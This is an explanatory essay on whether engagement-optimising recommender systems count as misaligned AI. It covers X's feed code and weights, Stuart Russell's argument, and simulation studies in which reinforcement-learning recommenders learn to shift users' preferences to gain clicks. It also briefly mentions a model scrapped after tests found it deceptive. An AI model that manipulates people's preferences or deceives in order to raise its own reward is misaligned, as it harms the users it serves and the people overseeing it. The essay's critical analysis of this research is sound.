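# Are recommender systems already a case of misaligned AI?

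## What does a recommender system optimize?

A recommender system is software that predicts how a person will respond to items such as posts, videos or products, and uses those predictions to choose and order what the person sees. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) lists the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. Amazon launched the first widely known recommender in the late 1990s, using a rule of the form "customers who bought this also bought that", and Netflix followed in 2000.

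Social media adopted the technology later. Early feeds showed posts from the accounts a user followed in chronological order. According to Brookings's *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*, such feeds scale badly because the volume of posts grows while users' free time does not, and because people who want a large audience post constantly to stay at the top. Arvind Narayanan's 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, cites Instagram's own figure that by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. Twitter began ranking its feed in 2016, and TikTok launched with ranking as the core of the product.

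Some AI researchers, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that recommender systems are already a case of misaligned AI because they optimize for something other than what their users want. Critics of that view blame the companies. Both sides make claims about what a recommender system optimizes, but that question has more than one answer because a modern feed combines a trained model, a formula that people write, and a series of tests that the company uses to decide which version to keep.

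### How a feed gets made

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides recommendation into four stages: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. These stages are easiest to follow on X, formerly Twitter, because it publishes much of its code. The description below draws on the documentation that X (2026) released in May and on *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the fuller code that X released in August.

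When a user opens the For You feed, the system first gathers candidate posts. This step is rough because the system has only a fraction of a second, too little time to examine every post on the platform closely. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches everybody else's posts. It turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Together they produce a few thousand candidates. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

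A second part of Phoenix, built on the same kind of neural network as a chatbot, then uses the user's record of likes, replies and shares to estimate the probability that they will like each candidate post, reply to it, repost it, follow its author, and so on. It makes about sixty such estimates per post, including some for unwelcome actions like muting the author or reporting the post. These measured actions, along with clicks and time spent, are called engagement. Most of the probabilities are small. According to Narayanan, users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

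The system then combines the estimates into one number. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight for a like × probability of a like) + (weight for a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Unwelcome actions carry negative weights, so a post that the user would probably report sinks.

X sorts posts by this score, then adjusts the ranking. If one author has several candidate posts, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. Another step spreads out similar posts. The system then picks 50 posts, runs a final check for spam, violence and similar problems, and shows 35.

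Finally, the platform logs what the user did with each post, and engineers use the log to train the next version of the model. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. The log is biased, because nobody can click on a post that the previous version never showed them, and because people pay more attention to posts near the top.

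### Who sets the weights

The model learns the probabilities from data, while people set the weights. Other platforms have a similar structure but use different measures. According to Narayanan, Facebook combines likes, reactions, reshares and comments, while YouTube ranks by expected watch time.

For years outsiders could see little of this. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found 13 places where the code X published in 2025 relied on a model, list or setting missing from the release. They also note that no such audit can confirm that a company runs the code it publishes. The August 2026 release did include working weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), lists them: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for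 a report.

The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, so many readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code explaining that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would have little effect without a very large weight. A weight therefore both corrects for how rare an action is and reflects how much the company cares about it, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of a given weight comes from each.

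The weights also change over time. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December 2026 by a commentator called Mick, a like now counts for 0.708 and "not interested" for −55.72. An invented example shows what a change of that size can do. Suppose a user follows two accounts, neither of which follows back. One has posted a photograph of a harbour and the other an attack on a politician. The model predicts that the user is more likely to like the photograph, more likely to reply to the attack, and more likely to tap "not interested" on the attack. In this example, the reply weight stays at 5 and no other actions count.

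| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Probability of "not interested" | Score, August weights | Score, December weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Attack | 0.04 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.084 | 0.067 |

In August the photograph scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.008 × 5 − 0.0005 × 43.2, or about 0.068, and the attack scores higher. With the December weights, the photograph scores higher. The user, the posts and the model's predictions are the same in both columns.

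Somebody seems to have been adjusting the published "not interested" weight by hand. Mick records −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October, and each step is an increase in size of exactly 10%. Sometimes the company changes a weight to produce a specific effect. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told readers in August that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in the feed, because people who replied angrily to a post then saw more like it. The company responded by raising the reply weight for posts by friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, as 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reported. Bier called this a 15-fold boost, but the code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which is a fourfold increase, and does so only for original posts between people who follow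 each other.

Users, rather than the company, can control the weights. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky whose workings users can inspect and change.

### One response or a long run of them

The example above covers only the user's immediate response to a post. A myopic system picks each item for its immediate expected response and ignores effects on later behaviour. A long-horizon system tries to maximize the total response over many future steps.

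A myopic system and a long-horizon system can recommend different videos. Suppose a video with a misleading thumbnail has a 10% chance of getting a click, and an honest one has an 8% chance. Suppose also that the misleading video annoys users, so that each of the next ten videos they see has only a 6% chance of a click, whereas after the honest one the chance stays at 8%. The myopic system compares 0.10 with 0.08 and shows the misleading video. The long-horizon system compares expected clicks over all eleven videos, which are 0.10 + 10 × 0.06 = 0.70 if it shows the misleading video first and 0.08 + 10 × 0.08 = 0.88 if it shows the honest one first, so it shows the honest one.

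Here the longer view favours the user, but with different numbers it might not. A long-horizon system credits an item for its effect on later engagement, whether that comes from earning the user's trust, forming a habit or changing what the user wants. Myopic systems can also have these effects, but they don't choose items in order to produce them.

Engineers usually build long-horizon systems with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and some companies have published accounts of using it on live platforms. X's published ranker is close to myopic. It predicts what one viewer will do with one post, and it scores each candidate post separately. According to X's documentation, the separate scoring is deliberate, so that a post's score does not depend on which other posts are in the batch.

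Some parts of these systems account for long-term effects. The score includes the probability that the user will follow the author, and a follow affects what the user sees long afterwards. X also sometimes lifts a little-seen post by a small account to around the fifteenth or sixteenth position, partly to find out whether people like it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that a less varied feed may be more engaging in the short term but worse for the user's experience over time, so platforms add variety after the ranking is done. They do this with hand-written rules against repetition, which address some of the long-term effects that the ranker leaves out.

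### The tests that decide what ships

An objective is a quantity that a system is built or trained to maximize, and a feed has more than one.

The predictive model is trained to be accurate. It does just as well by correctly forecasting that someone will ignore a post as by correctly forecasting a reply, and its training doesn't reward it for getting more replies. The system starts maximizing engagement only at the next step, when the formula sorts posts by weighted probabilities.

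Both of these sit inside an outer loop. Engineers constantly propose changes, such as a new model, a different weight or another filter, and the company chooses among them with A/B tests. Each test gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with a control group that keeps the old one. Narayanan describes a typical measure, the number of users in each group who open the app on a given day. The company ships only the versions that raise its chosen numbers.

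Each ranker may optimize only for the user's next response. But if the company keeps only the rankers whose users come back the next day, then over many rounds it selects for effects on later behaviour, even though none of the models plans ahead. This complicates the distinction between myopic and long-horizon systems. Such selection can determine which model a company deploys. In 2020 Facebook tested a model that demoted posts it predicted users would consider "bad for the world". The model worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version.

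This selection is also usually short-sighted. A company that makes many changes in six months can't run a six-month test of each one. In a long test at Facebook, sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. A test lasting a few weeks would have shown only the increase. Even a long test can't detect some effects. If a feed damages elections or public trust, the damage reaches the control group too, so the comparison shows no difference.

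### Proxies and misalignment

A company that runs a feed wants advertising revenue, users who return, and perhaps a good reputation. These goals don't help much in deciding whether to show a particular person a particular post. Engagement is more useful for that decision because the platform gets feedback on every post it shows. The company therefore uses engagement as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what it wants.

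Convenience also affects the choice of proxy. Researchers at YouTube explained in 2016 that they trained their model on what people watched rather than on thumbs-up ratings or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more viewing data. Narayanan objects that such data mostly records quick, automatic reactions, such as lingering on an angry video that one later regrets watching.

Here, a system is misaligned with a party if it pursues something other than what that party wants. A claim of misalignment has to name the party because the same feed can suit one and fail another. The obvious candidates are the developer, the user and society.

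In its early years, YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate, the share of shown videos that users click. This was misaligned with the company's own interests because it filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, and in 2012 YouTube switched to watch time. A feed of false election stories may be misaligned with society's interests even if it pleases the user and the company selling ads beside the stories.

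Ziv Epstein of Stanford University and co-authors have used "misaligned" to mean misaligned with users. 404 Media reported that they asked 715 American users of X about their values in the autumn of 2024 and collected their feeds through a browser extension. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to reflect their stated values, while posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to run against them. The algorithm could still have been doing exactly what X wanted.

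## What exactly does Stuart Russell argue?

Stuart Russell co-wrote the leading textbook on AI, and his 2019 book *Human Compatible* asks how people can keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. His argument about feeds takes up about a paragraph. Freitas-Groff (2021) quotes it at length before questioning it in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*

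Russell takes the algorithm's objective to be click-through. He says the best way to maximize it is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people things they already like to click on. The platform can then show these users items they are likely to click on, and earn more money. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. In his account, the algorithm learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to increase its own reward. He lists the consequences as the resurgence of fascism, the breakdown of the social contract that supports democracies around the world, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. He allows that some humans helped, then asks the reader to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

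A predictable user might bring in more clicks. In an invented example, one user clicks on 5% of political posts from each side, while another clicks on 9% from one side and 1% from the other. If both see an even mix, both click 5% of the time. Once the system knows which side the second user prefers, it can show only those posts and get 9%, but no selection of these posts will get more than 5% from the first user. A system that could turn the first user into the second would therefore gain clicks.

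Predictability alone doesn't make a user valuable to the platform, though. Someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing. A valuable user responds strongly to something the platform can supply, and could be a partisan or a person who watches every cricket highlight.

Russell's argument also depends on the system optimizing over a long horizon. A system that optimizes only for the next click isn't rewarded for changing what the user will click on next month. Russell made this condition explicit in a World Economic Forum podcast recorded around the time of his BBC Reith Lectures in late 2021. He said the algorithm learns a policy that maximizes clicks over the long term. The policy is a rule for choosing the next item based on everything shown so far and whether the user clicked on it. He compared this to planning a trip to San Francisco, where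 getting up from the chair is useful only because of the steps that follow.

### The standard model

Feeds are one example in Russell's wider case against what he calls the standard model of AI. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) writes that under this model, researchers consider a machine intelligent to the extent that they can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. People define the objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route-finding program gets a destination and looks for the best route there, and a reinforcement learning system gets a reward to maximize. Economists and control engineers work in much the same way, maximizing profit or minimizing cost.

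This works well when the machine can't do very much. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) ("Fully aligning AI with human interests is impossible") reports Russell's example of a robot that can only drive around a laboratory and obey commands such as "go to the lift". Its owner can foresee most of what might go wrong. Problems arise when a system has many more options in the real world, because people can't write down everything they care about, and the machine pursues only what they did write down. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

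In Russell's account, a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly are enough to produce a bad outcome, even if the machine has no malice or consciousness. Such a machine might also acquire resources or stop people from switching it off, because either step would help it reach its objective.

A recommender system is simple by this standard. Its only action is to choose what to show, and Russell told the World Economic Forum's podcast that it doesn't know human beings exist. The algorithm treats a person as a record of the last hundred or thousand items and the clicks they received. Russell uses feeds to suggest that even a simple system can do serious damage with the wrong objective.

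Russell proposes instead a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. Quanta Magazine illustrated the idea in 2020 with a robot deciding whether to book a woman an expensive hotel room. The robot estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. If every value in that range is equally likely, asking her first is worth 18 on average, because she will refuse in the 40% of cases where the room would make her worse off, and the remaining 60% average +30. The robot therefore does better by letting her overrule it.

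In a feed, this design would treat a click as evidence of what the user wants and revise its estimate if the user later regretted the click. In the standard model, the click is the goal, so regret matters only if it reduces future clicks.

Even with this design, a machine that aims to satisfy people's preferences could succeed by changing those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Russell describes this as an open research problem in a later book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. According to Quanta, he has suggested that machines could learn people's "meta-preferences", meaning their views on which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable.

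### The argument in seven premises

Russell doesn't number his premises, but the argument about feeds has at least seven:

1. Engagement is a poor proxy for what users and society want.
2. A system can raise its engagement score by changing its users' preferences.
3. The systems that companies have deployed have learned to do this.
4. The changes make people more extreme.
5. The result is against the users' own interests.
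6. The cause is a flaw in how people design AI, namely that they give a machine a fixed objective.
7. A more capable system built in the same way would do more damage.

Premise 3 depends on premise 2, since a system can't learn to raise its score by changing users unless changing them raises the score. But premise 3 could be false even if premise 2 is true. Freitas-Groff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users' preferences, though he doubts that current systems do. Making people more predictable is hard, so he expects any gain from it to be hidden by noise and by the larger gain from showing people what they already want.

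Freitas-Groff also points out that some effects only look like a preference shift. If a system introduces someone to a new YouTube channel, that person may go on to watch a dozen more of its videos, and a system could learn to recommend the channel for that reason. The viewer may simply have learned that the channel exists, with no change in taste.

The other premises are largely independent. YouTube's clickbait problem before 2012 was a failure of the proxy, as in premise 1, and didn't require anyone's preferences to change. Premise 4 could be true without premise 3, because a myopic system might make people more extreme by accident, for example by showing them angry posts that get quick replies. Premise 4 could also be false even if premise 3 were true, because a system might raise its score by turning people into cricket fans instead.

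Premise 5 needs evidence about people's welfare, and clicks and political opinions don't provide it. People are sometimes glad that their tastes have changed, and a feed that harms society can still suit the person using it.

Someone could accept the first five premises and still reject the sixth on the grounds that a company chose the objective and kept it because it was profitable. Russell argued about this in 2019 with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. Premise 7 rests mainly on the general argument about fixed objectives, which doesn't depend on feeds. If premise 3 were false, Russell would lose an example, but that argument would still stand.

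People who cite Russell often don't distinguish a modest claim from a strong one. The modest claim, which combines premises 1 and 5, is that companies built systems to maximize a bad proxy and this harmed users. To support it, researchers need to show that an engagement-ranked feed leaves people worse off than a realistic alternative would. The strong claim, which adds premises 2 and 3, is that the system has also learned to manipulate people. That requires evidence that the system chooses different items than it would if users' preferences were fixed. Premise 4 is a further claim about which way users change.

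### How Russell has restated it

Russell has repeated the argument many times since 2019, and how firmly he puts it varies with the setting.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell writes that content-selection algorithms "will, in pursuit of their long-term objective, learn to manipulate humans" to make their clicks more predictable. His only citation for this is an August 2019 *Wired* article he wrote with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg. He is more cautious about politics, writing that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism in many countries.

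In a 2021 interview with the *Guardian*, Russell described the danger as "something that's unfolding now". Davis (2021) paraphrased him as saying that the algorithms brainwash users so that their behaviour becomes more predictable. His first Reith Lecture, broadcast in December 2021, followed the book closely. In the part that the New Statesman (2021) quoted, he said that the algorithms had learned to modify the user's mind and that users with more extreme preferences "seemed to be more predictable".

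He was much more tentative on the World Economic Forum's podcast when asked how AI drives polarization. "We actually don't know the answer", he said, because the social media companies keep the facts locked away. He called the data available to researchers suggestive but inconclusive, and said that the algorithms had learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we built". He thought any polarization was a by-product the companies hadn't intended. He also gave people a larger role than the book does, saying that the clickbait and disinformation industries had hijacked the algorithms' ability to change users quickly.

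Russell gave the most carefully hedged version of his argument in July 2023, in testimony to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he wrote that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" that recommender systems learn to manipulate users through a long process of behaviour change. He linked this to polarization by appealing to "common sense", which suggests that people with extreme views and tastes are more predictable. He added that large-scale experiments to test the hypothesis were impossible because the companies were secretive and had failed to engage with researchers in good faith.

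He cited a 2022 paper that he wrote with Micah Carroll, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, presented it as evidence that certain recommender systems try to manipulate users' preferences, beliefs and mood. But the researchers simulated the users, so their results bear on premise 2, that changing users can raise the score, and can't establish premise 3, which concerns the systems companies actually run.

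In a December 2023 statement to a Senate forum on AI risk, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) made the claim without hedging. He wrote that in trying to maximize clicks or engagement, recommender systems "learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies". He gave this as an early example of the King Midas problem and added that these were very simple algorithms. For details, the statement refers readers to his July testimony, which is worded more cautiously.

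Russell goes further in an undated interview, according to a summary by getAbstract, a company that condenses books and talks. There, the effect is a mathematical result as well as an anecdote: optimizing hard on an incomplete objective pushes the variables it ignores to extreme values. For example, suppose a feed has 35 places, and a clickbait post always gets slightly more clicks than a useful one. If only clicks count, the best feed contains 35 clickbait posts, however small the difference. This is a good argument for premise 1, but it doesn't show that a real feed has much control over its users' political views, or that anyone has optimized one hard enough to push those views to an extreme.

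Russell has tended to hedge his claims when an interviewer pressed him for evidence or when he was writing formal testimony, and to drop the hedges when he used feeds as a brief example in an argument about something else, so his claims did not steadily soften over time. The evidence he cited in July 2023 was stronger than before because it included a published model, but it was still a model rather than an observed effect.

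Russell's latest remarks concern alignment in general. The Information interviewed him in October 2026 for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, after OpenAI scrapped a model that tests had found to be deceptive. According to InternetUA's account of the interview, he regrets the term "value alignment", which he says he first used in 2014, because people take it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable. If he is right, a company that replaced clicks with a better metric might improve its feed, but it would still be giving a machine a fixed objective.

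### Who took it up

Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon made a similar case in May 2019, before *Human Compatible* appeared. They proposed that effective altruists, who try to put money and work where they will do the most good, should prioritize aligning recommender systems with users' values. They argued that this work might also help align much more capable AI. Vendrov later acknowledged that the evidence was weak.

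Quanta's article presented YouTube as proof that misaligned AI had become a problem far sooner than expected. It cited a researcher who got recommendations for white supremacist videos after watching footage of Donald Trump's rallies, and who found that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. These examples are evidence of what the system recommended, but they don't show whether it changed anyone's preferences or had learned to. The notes to an 80,000 Hours podcast with Russell also used YouTube as the example, but added the word "reportedly".

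Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, published in January 2020, was an early sceptical response to *Human Compatible*. The reviewer admired the book and thought it made the risk from superintelligent machines sound normal by starting with harms that readers already believed in, such as algorithmic radicalization. But some of those harms were disputed. The reviewer cited studies that found YouTube's algorithm at the time didn't tend to radicalize viewers, while noting that earlier versions may have been worse. He concluded that only a careful reader would see that Russell appreciated most of the objections.

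Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, brought a version of the argument to a much larger audience. In April 2021 Harris was a witness, alongside executives from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, before the same Senate subcommittee that heard Russell two years later (Hendrix 2021, *Opening Testimonies*). In March 2023 Harris and Raskin joined the historian Yuval Noah Harari in a *New York Times* essay that described social media as humanity's first contact with AI, which humanity lost. They blamed primitive AI that selected content for engagement, and warned that newer systems able to create content would do more harm. Their case relies on premises 1, 4, 5 and 7, and doesn't require that systems have learned to change people's preferences.

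Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed the claim in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, writing that "social media feeds are an example of misaligned AI". He used feeds to explain the alignment problem, which he described as getting AI systems to act toward what people collectively want over the long term. He wrote that the algorithms are incredible at getting people to keep scrolling and clearly understand their short-term preferences, but do this by "exploiting something in your brain that overrides your long-term preference".

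Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that the algorithm changes what the user wants. Altman instead describes a user who has two sets of preferences from the start, and an algorithm that serves the short-term ones at the expense of the others. A myopic system could do that without changing the user. Altman therefore endorses the modest claim, that the proxy is bad and users suffer for it, and his essay is not evidence of learned manipulation.

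Justin Rosenstein, who helped create Facebook's like button, agrees about the harm but attributes it to a different cause. Rosenstein (2026), in *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People*, blames "economic misalignment", meaning that addiction is more profitable than connection. He separates this from technical alignment, getting a machine to do what its makers intended, since a perfectly obedient AI would still do whatever the economy rewards.

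Russell has acknowledged part of this. In a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he cites Danny Hillis's comparison of uncontrollable AI systems to fossil-fuel corporations that maximize profit at the expense of humanity's future. He also told the World Economic Forum's podcast that when an algorithm makes a lot of money, the company comes under pressure not to change it.

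## Why would an engagement maximizer change its users?

Premise 2 of Russell's argument is that a system can raise its engagement score by changing its users' preferences. A small invented example shows how this could happen and when it would not.

### A user who can change

Suppose a feed shows one user ten posts in a row, each either calm or extreme. The user starts out moderate, and clicks on calm posts with probability 0.5 and on extreme posts with probability 0.4. Each extreme post also has a 0.2 chance of permanently turning the user into someone who clicks on extreme posts with probability 0.8, starting with the next post.

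A myopic system compares click probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and shows a calm post every time. It gets 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 expected clicks, and the user never changes.

Now suppose the system shows only extreme posts. The first one earns 0.4 expected clicks. By the second there is a 20% chance that the user has changed, so it earns 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48. In general, the user is still moderate at post number t with probability 0.8^(t−1), so that post earns

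0.4 × 0.8^(t−1) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.8^(t−1)) = 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.8^(t−1)

Over ten posts, the extreme feed gets 8 − 2 × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 6.2, expected clicks. That is about 1.2 more than the calm feed gets, and there is an 89% chance that the extreme feed has changed the user by the end.

Showing the moderate user an extreme post lowers the expected clicks on that post by 0.1, but it has a 0.2 chance of raising the click rate from 0.5 to 0.8 on every later post. If n posts are still to come, the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.3 × n, or 0.06n, which is more than 0.1 when n is at least 2. A system that can tell when the user has changed gets slightly more clicks, 6.23 instead of 6.21, by going back to calm posts for the last two if the user is still moderate.

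Even if the chance of changing the user were one in a thousand instead of 0.2, an extreme post would increase expected clicks overall once more than 333 posts were still to come. By Narayanan's estimate, someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day sees about that many videos daily. But if the change wore off after 100 posts, the extreme post would gain only 0.03 of a click and lose 0.1. A system that learns from data would also have to detect a one-in-a-thousand effect in a large amount of noisy click data, which is close to Freitas-Groff's reason for doubting that current systems change users to gain clicks.

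### Freezing the user's preferences

We can test whether extreme posts are worthwhile because they change the user by holding the user's preferences fixed and working out the best policy again. Ten extreme posts now get 4.0 expected clicks and ten calm posts still get 5.0, so the best policy switches from extreme to calm. The extreme posts were worth showing only because they changed the user. The system therefore has an incentive to shift preferences, meaning that its best policy would be different if users could not change.

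A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested much the same experiment in a discussion of a video called *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* The commenter asked whether training would still select a model that showed as much extreme political content if that content did not make people's views more predictable, and guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term.

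Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) turned this kind of comparison into a formal definition in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They compare the policy a system learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things in the same situation, the system is exploiting what they call user tampering.

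The commenter's guess fits a version of the toy model in which the moderate user's click rate on extreme posts is 0.6 instead of 0.4 and everything else is the same. In that version, extreme posts win by 6.0 clicks to 5.0 even when preferences are frozen, so a myopic system shows them too. When the user can change, ten extreme posts still have an 89% chance of changing the user, and the feed earns about 7.1 clicks. But the system would have chosen the same posts even if the user couldn't change, so the change is a side effect.

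Both versions would look much the same to an outside observer, who would see a feed full of extreme posts and a user who comes to like them more. Evidence that a feed changed its users is therefore not enough to show that the system learned to change them.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define "incentive" more broadly in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They say an incentive for influence exists whenever every best policy makes a person's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. Both versions of the toy model contain an incentive by this definition, but only the first does by the counterfactual test.

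### Predictable users and easily satisfied ones

Making users more predictable, as Russell says the algorithm does, doesn't always increase clicks, because a user who never clicks is predictable too. In a third version of the toy model, each extreme post has a 0.2 chance of making the user stop clicking permanently. Ten extreme posts get only 1.8 expected clicks, so a system that maximizes clicks keeps showing calm posts.

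| Version of the toy model | Ten calm posts | Ten extreme posts, user can change | Ten extreme posts, preferences frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate on extreme posts goes from 0.4 to 0.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Click rate on extreme posts goes from 0.6 to 0.8 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Click rate on extreme posts is 0.4, then the user stops clicking on anything | 5.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

The result would be different if the system were scored on how often it correctly guessed whether the user would click. In the third version, it would then get about 8.2 out of ten guesses right by driving the user away with extreme posts, and only 5 by showing calm ones.

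In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied a recommender of this sort, scored on the accuracy of its predictions. They point out that it can improve its score either by predicting better or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. Russell's wording fits that system well, but it fits a click-maximizing system only if more predictable users also click more.

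"Easier to satisfy" better describes the preferences a click maximizer gains from. The phrase appears in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote and later cited to the Senate. The paper gives two reasons why some preferences might be easier to satisfy than others. More content may be available for them, or a strong taste for one type of content may produce more engagement than a lukewarm one.

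The change of wording matters for the political part of Russell's argument. Even if people with extreme views are more predictable, his argument also requires that they click more on what a feed can supply, and that recommendations can move people toward such views. Both may be true, but neither follows from predictability. The arithmetic doesn't favour extreme posts as such either, since swapping the words "calm" and "extreme" in the toy model would have the system turn people with extreme views into moderates.

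### What simulated systems learned

The toy model gives the best policy, but a learning system might not find it. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this on simulated users. Their system made 30 recommendations in a row to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. They trained it on five invented users. The strongly left-wing one, for example, clicked on left-wing articles 40% of the time and on the others 10% of the time. They also assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a ceiling of 75%. They based this loosely on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

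They trained the system with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The policy it learned for left-wing users had three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, and the user's responses revealed which way they leaned. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, although few of them got clicks. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles to a user whose preference for them had strengthened. For right-wing users, the policy was the same with left and right swapped. Nothing in the simulation could polarize centrist users, and the system served their existing taste. The policy followed the same three stages with partisan users it had not encountered in training.

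They also tested a cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training runs kept producing the manipulative policy when a mostly harmless one was about as good. But the result also means that manipulation gained the system very little, even in a world the researchers had built to allow it. They chose a simple version of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The versions based on large neural networks, which a real platform would need, don't have that guarantee and might miss such a small gain.

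Carroll and colleagues used a more elaborate model of the user in their 2022 paper. The model represents each user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle. The closer the two directions, the more the user gets out of the item. Users choose from the items on offer with some randomness. Their preferences then shift slightly toward those they expect the feed to satisfy, based on what it has just shown them. The paper adapts this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

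All users start near 130 degrees on the circle. The researchers made choices less random around 80 degrees and much less random around 270. Users whose choices are less random more reliably pick the items they like, so they produce more engagement. The model's design therefore makes predictable users easier to satisfy.

To judge whether a recommender has influenced people, we need to know how they would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues approximate this with a recommender that picks items at random, and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". With random recommendations, their simulated users drifted mostly toward 80 degrees. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning instead gathered them around 270 degrees, and a myopic one pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

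The researchers then scored the items users had picked against three sets of preferences: those the user had at the time, those the user started with, and those the user would have had under the random recommender.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
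| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The paper's summary result, that the reinforcement learning policy did 35% worse than the myopic one, is based on the sum in the last column. On engagement alone (the first column of scores), reinforcement learning did 31% better. Its users liked the items they picked, but those items were worth about nothing by the standards the users had started with.

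The penalty adds the second and third scores to the training objective, so the system loses points if it moves people a long way from either set of preferences. The penalized system got by far the highest sum, as expected, since it was trained to maximize that sum. Its engagement was about 30% lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning and 8% lower than with the myopic system. The researchers describe this loss as slight, but a company might disagree.

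A real platform can't look up its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer them from records of what the simulated users had seen and picked, and to forecast how those preferences would change under a new recommender. The forecasts correctly ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one, but they overestimated the unpenalized system's sum, predicting 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

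Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ. The random recommender is also a doubtful stand-in for how preferences would develop naturally, and natural preferences may not be the ones that ought to count.

### How a myopic system can end up doing the same

If long horizons cause the trouble, the obvious remedy is to keep the system myopic, but Krueger and colleagues found that this is harder than it sounds. They distinguish between an incentive that is present, because some behaviour would raise the score, and one that the training procedure also reveals to the system. A myopic recommender might get more clicks from changed users, but the incentive to change them stays hidden as long as nothing in its training connects today's recommendation with tomorrow's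 clicks.

They tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. In each round it either cooperates or defects. Defecting always adds half a point in the current round and takes a full point off the next one. Always cooperating therefore averages 0 points a round and always defecting averages −0.5, but an agent that counts only the current round should still defect.

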